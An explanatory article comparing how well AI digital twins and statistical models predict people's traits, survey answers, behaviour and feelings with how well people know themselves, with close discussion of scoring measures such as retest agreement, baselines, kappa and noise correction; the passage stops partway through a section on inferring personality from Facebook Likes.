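# How accurately AI can predict a person's preferences and psychology, and when it could rival self-knowledge

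## What is being compared, and how it is scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can use what a person has said, written or done to predict other things about that person, such as a score on a personality test, an answer in an opinion survey or a choice in an experiment. Social scientists use these systems to try out studies before running them on people, and companies sell them for market research and hiring. A larger claim is that they could come to know people better than people know themselves. How close they are to this depends on what the claim covers and, more than one might expect, on how the scores are calculated.

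The most prominent claim that AI could rival self-knowledge comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *When Artificial Intelligence Knows Too Much (or Too Little) About You* (Lev-Ram, 2019) reports that he told a Stanford audience to get to know themselves better "because now, you've got competition". He went further at Davos in January 2020, arguing that someone with enough biological knowledge, computing power and data could learn a stranger's personality type, political views, sexual preferences, fears and hopes, and predict their feelings and decisions (World Economic Forum, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, 2020). In an interview, he says the algorithms will never be perfect and need only be "better than the average human being" (ServiceSpace, *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*). The comparison is therefore with ordinary self-knowledge, meaning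 how accurately people can report or predict their own traits, opinions, behaviour, feelings and wants.

### Five claims in one

Harari's list runs together several things that a machine might get right, and they differ in who or what supplies the correct answer.

A trait is a lasting tendency, and psychologists most often measure the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Studies usually score a model's predictions against the person's self-report, meaning their own answers to a questionnaire. A model scored this way can at best match the self-report, so the study can't show that the model is more accurate. To show that a model judges someone's extraversion better than they do, researchers need a different standard, such as ratings from several friends or a record of how the person behaves.

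People have much more authority over their current opinions. It would be strange to tell someone who has thought about capital punishment that a computer has shown they are wrong about their own view. But a survey answer is only a rough record of an opinion, because people misread questions, hesitate between neighbouring options and change their minds within hours. A model could therefore predict someone's general view more accurately than a single answer records it, even though the person is still the authority on what they think.

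Later behaviour is the easiest to score, because anyone can check whether a person voted or stayed at home. The person and the AI can both forecast it, and either can be wrong. Later feelings are a little harder to score. Once someone has started a new job or divorced, their own report is the best evidence of how it feels, but neither their forecast nor the AI's has that authority beforehand.

The hardest predictions to score are those about people's reflective preferences, meaning what they would want after informed thought. These can differ from stated preferences (what people say they want) and from revealed preferences (what their choices suggest they want). For example, a smoker might say they want to quit but buy a packet every morning, and might never have looked into the treatments. Their stated and revealed preferences conflict, and no one has observed their reflective preference.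 Because there is no known answer to compare a model's prediction with, none of the scores below applies directly.

A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. Most of the numbers below are about traits and current opinions, but the alarming part of Harari's argument is about feelings and decisions.

### Predicting a withheld answer

Much recent work uses large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage and can therefore answer questions. Researchers give the model one real person's data, such as an interview transcript or a few hundred survey answers, and instruct it to answer as that person would. The result, called a digital twin, is an ordinary language model that has been given a long description of the person. It need not resemble the person's mind.

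To test a twin, researchers withhold some of the person's answers, have the model predict them, and compare the predictions with the real answers. The rest of the model's input must not give the withheld answers away. If the interview transcript includes "I'm divorced", for example, the model can simply copy the person's marital status. To prevent this, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, checked 54,694 pairings of survey items with interview questions and dropped 27 survey items that were too similar to an interview question. Most of the numbers below come from their November 2026 revision, which used Claude Opus 5.5 to rebuild the twins of 1,052 US adults.

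### Consistency and foresight

A score of 73% correct means little unless we know how well a human would have done. There are two possible human standards, and they are easy to confuse.

The usual benchmark is retest agreement, which is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again, typically two weeks later. Park and colleagues' participants gave the same answer on 79.5% of 150 items from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. In one sample in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answer to duplicate personality items about 73% of the time.

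The alternative to retest agreement is self-prediction, in which people forecast what they will do, choose or feel, and researchers later check whether they were right. Retest agreement measures consistency, and people can be consistent without predicting themselves accurately, or the reverse. Someone who predicts every January that they will go to the gym, but never goes, gives consistent answers that are wrong each time. Someone with volatile moods may answer a wellbeing question differently every week and still correctly predict that their answers will vary.

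Nobody in Park and colleagues' study made such a forecast about their own answers, so the 79.5% measures how consistently people answer surveys, not how well they know their own opinions. The 85% reported for the first version of those twins doesn't measure self-knowledge either, because it is the model's accuracy divided by the participants' consistency. To find out whether a model has more foresight than a person, researchers need both to predict the same later outcome, and this is the test that matters for behaviour and feelings.

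How consistently a model repeats its answers does not measure how accurate they are. When asked the same GSS questions twice, the twins with both interview and survey data repeated 95% of their answers, while the people they were modeled on repeated 80%. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) measured repeatability over ten runs on a vaccine-safety item, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and found 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini. A rerun also differs from a human retest. As *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) points out, rerunning a model isolates the randomness in how it generates answers, while a person's second answer also reflects the occasion and any real change since the first.

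### Scoring an answer

The simplest score is exact agreement:

exact agreement = number of answers the model gets exactly right ÷ number of questions

It suits questions with separate options, such as which candidate someone voted for. On a seven-point scale it is harsh, since a prediction of 6 for someone who answered 5 counts the same as a prediction of 1. For scales, a measure of closeness makes more sense:

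closeness = 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range of the scale)

The mean absolute deviation is the average distance between prediction and answer. Dividing it by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1 gives an accuracy score. Predicting 6 when the person said 5, on a scale from 1 to 7, scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. That example comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which reports 19 new studies on people and their digital twins. Its results show how easy it is to score well on this measure. Random answers scored 0.629, a language model with no information about the person 0.734, one with 14 demographic facts 0.746, and the full twins, with answers to more than 500 questions, 0.748. Most of the twins' score comes from the fact that a guess near the middle of a scale is never very far off, so 0.748 doesn't mean they were three-quarters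 of the way to perfect prediction. If answers are spread evenly over a scale, guessing the midpoint every time scores 0.75.

Correlation avoids this problem but introduces another. It measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, but it can be calculated in two ways. The first takes a single question and correlates across people, which tests, for example, whether the people the model rates as more generous in fact give more. The second takes a single person and correlates across questions, which tests whether the model predicts which of that person's answers are higher and which are lower. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports both, calling the first item-level correlation and the second participant-profile correlation.

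The profile correlation can be high even for a model that cannot tell people apart. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model that predicts the average profile for everyone will match the shape of most individuals' profiles quite well. The profile and across-people correlations differed widely in Park and colleagues' economic games, in which people divided or invested real money. Twins given only demographic facts had a profile correlation of 0.56 with the people they simulated, but a correlation of 0.04 across people within each game. They reproduced which games draw larger amounts but almost nothing about who gives more. The interview-based twins scored 0.48 on profile and 0.11 across people. On the Big Five, they scored 0.83 on profile and 0.56 across people, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 for the participants' own retests.

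The correlation across people is the relevant measure of whether an AI can predict a particular person, because it captures individuation, which is how far a model's predictions for that person correctly differ from its predictions for others. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20 across people, and they note that Park and colleagues' much higher figure is a correlation across questions. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to.

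Correlation across people, however, does not show whether predictions are too high or too low overall. Suppose two people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time and does not distinguish them. A model that predicts 3 and 5 is also off by one point each time, but it ranks them correctly. Peng and colleagues found nearly this pattern in one outcome. Adding the full data made the twins much better at ranking people, raising the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but hardly better at predicting each person's score, with closeness rising only from 0.892 to 0.907.

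A match on the average is worth even less, because a model can achieve it by giving nearly the same answer for everyone. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports how 31 models responded to one item, "I don't like changes". One model averaged 1.99 on the five-point scale, very close to the human mean of 2.07, by answering 2 in 552 of 560 draws. The standard deviation of its answers across simulated people was 0.07, compared with 0.83 across real people.

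Predicting each person's answer can conflict with reproducing the distribution of answers in a population. If 70% of people with a certain background say yes and the model has no other information, its best guess for each of them is yes. That guess is right 70% of the time, but it produces a simulated population in which everybody agrees. To reproduce the population, the model would have to answer no for 30% of people, often the wrong ones, and its individual score would fall. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* found that better agreement with individuals can come with a worse fit to the distribution of answers, and this conflict is one likely reason. The worse fit matters a good deal for polling, but much less for judging whether a model can predict a particular person's answers.

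### A worked example

Two more scores build the human standard into the number itself. Normalised accuracy divides by retest agreement:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy ÷ person's retest agreement

The share of the gap closed also takes account of a baseline, the score one can reach without knowing anything about the individual:

share of gap closed = (model − baseline) ÷ (retest agreement − baseline)

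Park and colleagues' GSS results show how much the choice of baseline matters. In the table, the baseline is the most common answer to each question.

| Prediction | Exact agreement | Normalised accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Twin with interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
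| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

The fine-tuned model had extra training on other participants' answers to the very questions it was predicting, an advantage that the ordinary twins lacked.

Giving the majority's answer to every question scores a normalised accuracy of 0.75, so only the range between 0.75 and 1 reflects anything specific to the individual. The twin scores 0.92, which covers about two-thirds of that range. This is a substantial result, but it doesn't mean the twin is 92% of the way to the person.

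The gap measure also has a weakness, because its value depends on the baseline. The interview-and-survey twin closes 85% of the gap when the baseline is random guessing, which gets 35% right, but 65% when the baseline is the demographic twin. Park and colleagues give the 65% figure. The most common answer in the sample can't be known before running the survey, but the most common answer in an older survey is almost as accurate. On the 132 items that the public 2022 GSS shares with the study, the GSS's most common answer was right 56.3% of the time and the sample's own was right 57.2% of the time.

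Cohen's kappa, an older statistic, handles the problem by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On 67 items about politics and voting, the interview-and-survey twins matched the answers of the people they modeled 71% of the time, and those people matched their own answers 78% of the time when asked again, a ratio of 0.91. Measured by kappa, the figures are 0.41 and 0.56, a ratio of 0.73. Two quite different corrections for easy guessing therefore both lower the ratio from "over 90%" to around 70%.

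Averaging can also make normalised scores misleading. On the Big Five, the interview-and-survey twins had a profile correlation of 0.86 and the participants' retest correlation was 0.95, which gives a ratio of 0.91. Park and colleagues' table, however, gives a normalised value of 1.00. They probably computed the ratio for each person and then averaged the ratios, which would let a few people with very low retest correlations pull the average up. Their main text now reports raw accuracy beside raw consistency, which is the better practice.

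All this applies even more to commercial claims. In November 2026 the New York company millionways launched Thorsten-4, a model that it says predicts how people think, decide and act. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) examined the accompanying claim of 90% accuracy. Without a baseline and a named measure, we can't tell whether 90% is impressive, because always guessing yes would be that accurate on some questions.

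### Why retest agreement is not a ceiling

A model could easily score above 79.5%, the rate at which people repeat their own answers.

Someone who answers a question at random, with a 90% chance of saying yes and a 10% chance of saying no, won't always give the same answer twice. Both answers will be yes 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both will be no 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the retest agreement is 82%. A model that always guesses yes is right 90% of the time. It scores higher than the retest because the person's second answer varies at random and the model's guess doesn't.

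The result holds for any number of options. If a person gives the possible answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, retest agreement is p₁² + p₂² + …, while the best fixed guess is right with the largest of those probabilities. The sum of squares is at most the largest probability, and the two are equal only when the person never varies or picks evenly among the answers they use. The largest probability is at most the square root of the sum of squares. With an average retest agreement of 79.5%, the best possible score is therefore between 79.5% and about 89%. It is near the top of that range if people vary a little on every question, and at the bottom if they choose evenly between two answers on some questions and never vary on the rest. If the true ceiling were 89%, the interview-and-survey twin would have closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling instead of 67%,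 and the fine-tuned model about 53% instead of 79%.

On some individual items, AI predictions have already matched people's answers better than their own retest answers did. With the older GPT-4o twins in Park and colleagues' study, accuracy was 97% on marital status, or 1.02 times the participants' agreement with themselves, and 83% on whether they had a supervisor at work, or 1.05 times. Both items are mundane facts. The interview asked about marital status directly, so the twins had the answer, while participants sometimes made mistakes on the form.

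A model that beats retest agreement predicts a person's answers better than one noisy sample of those answers does. This does not show that the model knows more than the person does. If someone asked the person in the yes-or-no example "what do you usually say?", they would also answer yes and be right 90% of the time. Only a head-to-head test between the model and the person could show which knows more.

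The example also suggests that a single guess is the wrong thing to ask for. The most informative prediction about this person is the number 0.9. Researchers can score such probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the answer came up, 0 if not), where lower is better. A skill score then compares it with a reference forecast:

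Brier skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score)

Park and colleagues used the percentage of the whole sample that chose each answer as their baseline. For 200 participants, the interview-and-survey twins scored 0.28 and the demographic twins 0.03, so demographics barely improved on that baseline.

### Correcting for noise

The same reasoning works for correlations. If every answer is a stable part plus random error, the retest correlation is lowered by the error in both answers. A perfect model of the stable part would have no error of its own, so its correlation with a single answer would be lowered only by the error in that answer, and would equal the square root of the retest correlation. On the GSS items with ordered options, the retest correlation across people was 0.76, so a perfect model would correlate with any single answer at √0.76, or about 0.87.

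Charles Spearman's correction for unreliability, from the early twentieth century, turns this round. It estimates what the correlation would have been without noise on either side:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the person's answers × reliability of the model's answers)

The interview-and-survey twins' observed correlation on those items was 0.64. The person's answers have a reliability of 0.76, and the model's answers, measured by running it twice, have a reliability of 0.98. The corrected correlation is therefore 0.64 ÷ √(0.76 × 0.98), or 0.74.

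The corrected correlation of 0.74 should be compared with 1, because the correction has already removed the noise. Comparing it with the retest correlation of 0.76 would wrongly suggest that the twin nearly matches the person. With the noise left in, the twin's correlation is 0.64, and a perfect model of people's stable answers would reach 0.87. Both comparisons put the twin roughly three-quarters of the way to a perfect model on the correlation scale.

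Correcting for noise in the model's answers is also somewhat suspect, because it credits the model with predictions it did not make, though averaging many runs would recover some of them. Correcting for noise in a person's answers, by contrast, estimates the opinion behind those answers. On the GSS, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-4o by about four points in raw accuracy. GPT-4o's answers varied much more between runs, so it received a larger correction, after which the two models were indistinguishable.

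These calculations all assume that the errors on the two occasions are independent and that nothing real changed in between. Neither assumption is quite true. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes them look more reliable than they are, while real changes of mind make them look less reliable. Surveys with three or more waves can separate real change from random error, because real change builds up over time and random error does not. Hout and Hastings used this method to estimate reliability from GSS panels with waves two years apart, and Park and colleagues compared those estimates with their own two-week retest on 131 shared items. The retest correlations averaged 0.81 and the reliabilities 0.73, which is consistent with little real change over two weeks and some repetition of remembered answers. Using the lower figure reduces the ceiling to √0.73, or about 0.85,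 which is still above the retest correlation of 0.81.

The comparison favours the twins in a less obvious way, because their interview and survey data came from the same wave as the answers they were predicting. Anything that influenced a participant's responses that week could have affected both. When scored against the second wave instead, the interview-and-survey twins fell from 72.8% to 70.7%, while the demographic twins, which had no such data, lost only a tenth of a point. The second-wave score is arguably the fairer one to compare with the retest, because person and twin are then both using first-wave information to match second-wave answers. Assuming the baseline stays the same, using that score lowers the share of the gap closed from 67% to about 56%.

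## How well people know and predict themselves

Psychologists measure self-knowledge, rather than consistency, by comparing what people report or predict about themselves with independent evidence, such as the result of an experiment, a recording of their day or the public record of who voted. In fifty years of these comparisons, people's accuracy has varied too much to set a single standard for AI to meet. People explain their own choices badly in some experiments and very well in others, and they often describe their habits no better than a friend could.

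### Explaining one's own choices

The best-known case against self-knowledge is about the causes of behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked why they took a job or liked a film, people name a plausible cause, and they are right only when that cause happens to be the real one.

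In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked directly. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but gave other reasons for their answers, for example that their mother used Tide.

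People also reported influences that weren't there. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's reported emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted nearly the same effect. This is the most telling result for Nisbett and Wilson's theory, because it suggests that readers explained their reactions with the same common-sense psychology that the other students used to predict them. If so, a sensible outsider should be able to explain someone's choices about as well as that person can, and a language model trained on a great deal of common-sense psychology might too.

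The experiments are less conclusive than the theory. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In a 1978 reply, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out that a difference between groups does not show what caused any one person's answer. In the detergent study, if 20% of students gave the expected answer after learning the word pairs and 10% would have given it anyway, then about half of those who said "Tide" were not influenced by the word pairs, and "my mother uses it" may have been the true reason. Ben Newell and David Shanks similarly argued in 2014 that a shopper who examines the stockings from left to right, and sticks with the latest pair unless an earlier one seemed better, will tend to choose one on the right while sincerely judging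 quality.

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues complained that no research programme had continued this work, despite its fame. Their own experiment lets researchers know when a particular person is explaining a choice they didn't make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

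Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps immediately, and no more than 26% including those they mentioned afterwards. They explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some cited features that only the wrong face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile when the face in front of them was solemn, so they had kept some trace of the real choice. The researchers called this effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) found it with jam and tea too, where shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many participants still miss the swaps when researchers account for attention, engagement with the task and social pressure.

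Choice blindness shows that people can give a fluent, sincere explanation of a choice based on whatever is in front of them at the time. A digital twin built from interviews could therefore reproduce someone's account of their choices perfectly and still be wrong about what caused them. But many of the participants may not have cared which face they preferred, and most people would notice a swap in something very important to them.

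People do much better when they can see the possible causes. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) gave American participants 100 choices between two rental homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had put on each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the actual choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one sample and 0.86 in another. For choices between real films, it was 0.57. Around half of the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without such people the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

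The researchers also tested whether common sense could explain this accuracy. They showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights correctly. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts them at roughly 0.63 and 0.32. Of 147 decision scientists who predicted the participants' correlation for homes, only three expected it to be as high as 0.80, and the average guess was 0.44.

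Nisbett and Wilson could reply that labelled attributes are noticeable, plausible causes, which people should report correctly, especially since the participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. Their theory has more difficulty explaining why the observers did worse, since they had the same choices and much the same common sense. So for this kind of choice, the strong claim that people have no special access to their reasons looks wrong. But the study can't show whether people know their reasons better than a machine does, because the "correct" weights came from a computer model fitted to the choices.

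### Traits and daily habits

Friends are better placed to rival self-knowledge of traits, since they see much of what a person does. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Simine Vazire proposed that two properties of a trait determine who judges it best. Observability is how easily others can see the trait. Someone can be anxious throughout a dinner party without anybody noticing, so people should judge their own neuroticism better than their friends do. Evaluativeness is how good or bad it is to have the trait. Most people care whether they are intelligent, which can distort how they see themselves, so their friends should judge their intelligence better than they do.

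Vazire tested this self-other knowledge asymmetry model on 165 people, who rated themselves, received ratings from friends and strangers, and took a series of laboratory tests. People were the best judges of their own traits related to neuroticism, and friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect. All three groups of raters judged extraversion about equally well.

Vanity only partly explains why people misjudge themselves. In *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Vazire notes that motives can distort self-perception in many directions. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, she adds that close friends and relatives often rated people's intelligence and looks more favourably than the people themselves did, but still gave higher ratings to those who really were more intelligent or better looking. Some people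 overrated themselves and others underrated themselves, and the self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality.

Bias is how far predictions are too high or too low on average, and discrimination is how well they separate people who are high on a trait from people who are low on it. The friends' ratings were biased but discriminated well. If everybody had overrated their own intelligence by the same amount, the self-ratings would have discriminated well too.

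*Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008) made this comparison in daily life rather than in a laboratory. In the study, 79 students rated how much they did each of 20 everyday things compared with the average person, and up to three friends, parents or partners rated each student in the same way. The students then wore a small recorder for four days, which captured 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes, and research assistants coded the students' behaviour from the recordings. The table gives the correlation between the ratings and the recordings for some of these behaviours.

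| Behaviour | Rated by the student | Rated by friends and family |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Talking on the phone | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Arguing | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Spending time with others | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The students were no more accurate overall than the people who knew them, and a single friend's accuracy averaged 0.23. However, when Vazire and Mehl asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, about 25 everyday behaviours, the residents expected people to know themselves much better than others know them for every behaviour except laughing.

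The averages are more reliable than the individual rows, because with only 79 students, just three of the 20 differences were statistically significant, and one would be expected by chance. Four days is also a short sample, which lowers all the correlations, and a microphone can't pick up kindness or ambition. Predictions that used both sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.33 with the recordings, so the students and their friends each knew things the others did not.

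Other studies disagree about whether people or those who know them are more accurate, and the result depends largely on who records what happened. In Kolar and colleagues' laboratory study, which Vazire and Mehl review, acquaintances' ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with observed behaviour, compared with 0.28 for self-ratings. When Shrauger and colleagues asked people to predict events in their lives over six months, the people themselves did better than those close to them, but the outcomes were also self-reported, and people tend to agree with themselves whether or not they are right. *An other perspective on personality*, a much larger synthesis covering 44,178 people in 263 samples, supports the use of ratings by others and describes the method as dramatically underused.

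Self-ratings are still useful. Vazire and Carlson call people's perceptions of their own personality "largely accurate", with important omissions. But a model that only reproduces someone's questionnaire answers will have the same omissions.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

People greatly overestimate how likely they are to do good deeds. In a study published in 2000, the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked Cornell University students about an upcoming charity sale of daffodils. Of these students, 83% predicted that they would buy at least one flower, and they expected 56% of their peers to do so. Only 43% bought one, so the students predicted their peers' behavior much more accurately than their own.

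One reason is that people ignore their circumstances when they predict their own behaviour. Jarrett (2012), in *Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own*, describes experiments by Emily Balcetis and Dunning. In one, a researcher knocked over a box of jigsaw pieces, and students were 27% less likely to help clear up in a group than alone. Others who only imagined the scene predicted a drop of 22% for their peers but none for themselves. In another, students in a bad mood gave 23% less to charity, but the predictors thought their mood would not affect their own generosity.

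These findings are about bias, but people's predictions about themselves can be badly biased on average and still track how people differ from one another. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in about 34 days on average and took about 56, but those who expected to take longer generally did. Epley and Dunning made the general point in 2006. In their later experiments, people overestimated how often they would do desirable things such as voting, while their predictions about peers were nearly unbiased. But people's predictions about themselves were better at identifying who would do these things.

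The distinction matters for comparisons with AI because biased self-predictions are easy to beat. In the daffodil study, at most 60% of the students' predictions could have been right, and only if every buyer had predicted buying. Predicting that nobody would buy would have been right 57% of the time, so a model could roughly match the students without knowing anything about any of them.

People often fail to do what they sincerely intend to do. In a 2002 review of earlier research, Paschal Sheeran found a correlation of 0.53 between what people intend and what they do. About half of those who intended to act failed to, whereas few people acted without having intended to. Since something else might cause both the intention and the action, Thomas Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions to see how much behaviour changed as a result. Raising intentions by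 0.66 standard deviations changed behaviour by only 0.36.

Voting is an especially good test of self-prediction because American states keep public records of who voted. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, And Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, matched more than 29,000 interviews from three elections to these records. The table counts only people who gave a definite yes or no. The last two columns are calculated from their figures. "Same guess for all" is the baseline of guessing that everyone votes in 2008 and 2011 and nobody votes in 2009.

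| Election | Turnout of those who said yes | Turnout of those who said no | Correct self-predictions | Same guess for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential, 2008 | 87% | 55% | 86% | 86% |
| New Jersey, 2009 | 46% | 29% | 52% | 59% |
| Wisconsin recall, 2011 | 83% | 40% | 80% | 78% |

As yes-or-no forecasts, people's predictions about their own voting were hardly more accurate than the baseline, and less accurate in New Jersey. They still contained some information, because people who said yes were always more likely to vote than those who said no. New Jersey was an unusually hard case because the survey covered only Black and Hispanic voters who had turned out in 2008 but not in 2006, and because callers began by saying they wanted to encourage people to vote, which made it awkward to say no.

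Past voting predicted turnout better than people's own predictions did in all three elections. In the 2008 surveys, a statistical model using age, gender and people's own predictions explained 4.0% of the variation in turnout. Replacing the predictions with voting history raised this to 10.8%, and using both raised it to 12.3%. Of the people who said they would not vote in 2008 but had voted in both previous general elections, 76% voted. Poor memory doesn't seem to explain the bad forecasts. In Wisconsin, 80% of people correctly recalled whether they had voted three or four months earlier, and Rogers and Aida ruled out memory as the cause based on a survey experiment there.

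Some people may also have known their chances of voting better than their answers suggested. Rogers found in *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote* that campaign callers could tell which of the people who promised to vote were likely to do it. People the callers rated as certain to vote were twice as likely to turn out as those they rated as unlikely. A second study traced the callers' success to nonverbal signs of uncertainty and deception. People say yes on the phone partly to be polite, so their answers may overstate how likely they privately think they are to vote. To compare people with AI fairly, researchers should ask people for a probability in private and preferably pay them for accuracy.

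### Predicting one's own feelings

Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting. Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson did much of the work on it. Their main finding, the impact bias, is that people expect events to affect their feelings more strongly and for longer than they do. In one of their studies, published in 1998, assistant professors expected to be much unhappier in the years after being denied tenure than former colleagues who had been denied it actually were. Gilbert and Wilson think this happens mainly because people focus on the event and forget what else will be going on in their lives, and because they underestimate how well they will come to terms with a disappointment.

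Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of this bias comes from how researchers word their questions. When people are asked how they will feel if their candidate loses an election, they may describe how they will feel about the loss. When researchers later ask how they are feeling in general, their answers also reflect other things that affect their mood, such as lunch, work and the weather. Levine and colleagues found that people predicted the intensity of their feelings much more accurately when both questions were clearly about the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the impact bias also appears in studies without this problem. Researchers therefore still dispute the size of the bias, but few doubt that people sometimes overestimate how strongly they will feel.

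As with behaviour, the accuracy of people's predictions about their feelings depends on more than bias. In 2012, Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed earlier studies to see whether people who expected to feel better than others did feel better. They tended to, but the relationship was modest, with an average correlation of 0.28.

People can sometimes predict their own reactions better from a stranger's experience than from their own judgment. In 2009 Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Those who relied on the other woman's report made errors about half as large as those who saw the photograph and profile. Even so, most of them thought the photograph and profile would give the better prediction.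 This part of the study had only 25 participants, but a second experiment with 88, about reactions to criticism from a peer, gave the same result. Later work by some of the same researchers found that a stranger's reaction is only sometimes the better guide.

The stranger had never met the woman, but she knew how pleasant the date was. Since people react to many things in similar ways, this was a better guide than the woman's own imagination. The result doesn't show that the stranger knew the woman better than she knew herself, though it is often told that way. In the terms used for AI, the stranger's report is closer to a baseline than to individuation. A model that had read thousands of accounts of divorce or early retirement could likewise beat people's forecasts of their own feelings with no insight into the individual. It would do worst with people whose reactions are unusual, who also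 have the most to gain from a personal prediction.

### What people do know

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about themselves, including facts about their past, what they are paying attention to, and their current sensations. They added that nearly all psychologists and philosophers would say people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than any observer does. They disputed that people can also see how these came about.

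In a study of everyday emotion, Spain and colleagues had people carry a beeper for eight days and report their mood at random moments. People's ratings of their own personality predicted these moods more accurately than ratings by those who knew them. The moods were also self-reported, which would be a serious flaw in a study of behaviour, but there is no better measure of a feeling at the moment someone has it. People may even have some access to attitudes that psychologists once regarded as hidden. In studies in Canada, the United States and Germany, people predicted their own scores on tests of implicit attitudes fairly well, although less so online. The earlier review *Self-Knowledge* lists gaps between implicit and explicit mental processes among the reasons that people lack full access to their own minds.

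People know what they plan to do before anyone else does, but the evidence on intentions suggests that they are much less reliable judges of whether they will do it. For example, someone who intends to resign on Friday may have told nobody, yet may not go through with it.

How hard it is for AI to rival self-knowledge therefore depends on the domain. It is easier for everyday habits, since students' and their friends' estimates of the students' behavior each correlated only 0.26 with four days of recordings. For turnout, a list of past votes already predicts better than the voter does, and for feelings about a future event, another person's experience may be enough to match the person's own prediction. Self-knowledge is hardest to rival for present feelings, unspoken plans and private memories, because the person has information that nobody else has. A model can get these right only if the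 person has disclosed them or left some trace of them in the data.

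## Inferring personality from writing and digital records

What people post, click and talk about reveals a good deal about their personality. Researchers have used computers to score these traces for more than a decade, mostly for the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (organisation and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and assertiveness), agreeableness (empathy and cooperativeness) and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and unstable moods). Studies usually compare the computer's scores with the person's own questionnaire. A few also compare them with friends' judgments, or check them against other evidence, such as a clinical interview.

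### Facebook Likes

The older method starts with a large group of people who have filled in a personality questionnaire and also shared their Facebook Likes, meaning the pages for bands, brands, films and so on that they clicked to endorse. Researchers make a table with a row for each person and a column for each page, and enter 1 where the person Liked the page and 0 where they didn't. A regression then finds a weight for every page:

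predicted extraversion = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Each x is the 1 or 0 for one page. The regression sets the constant a and the weights b so that the predictions come as close as possible to the questionnaire scores. If people who Like a certain nightclub tend to describe themselves as outgoing, the nightclub gets a positive weight. The researchers then apply the weights to people outside the training group and compare the predictions with those people's questionnaire scores.

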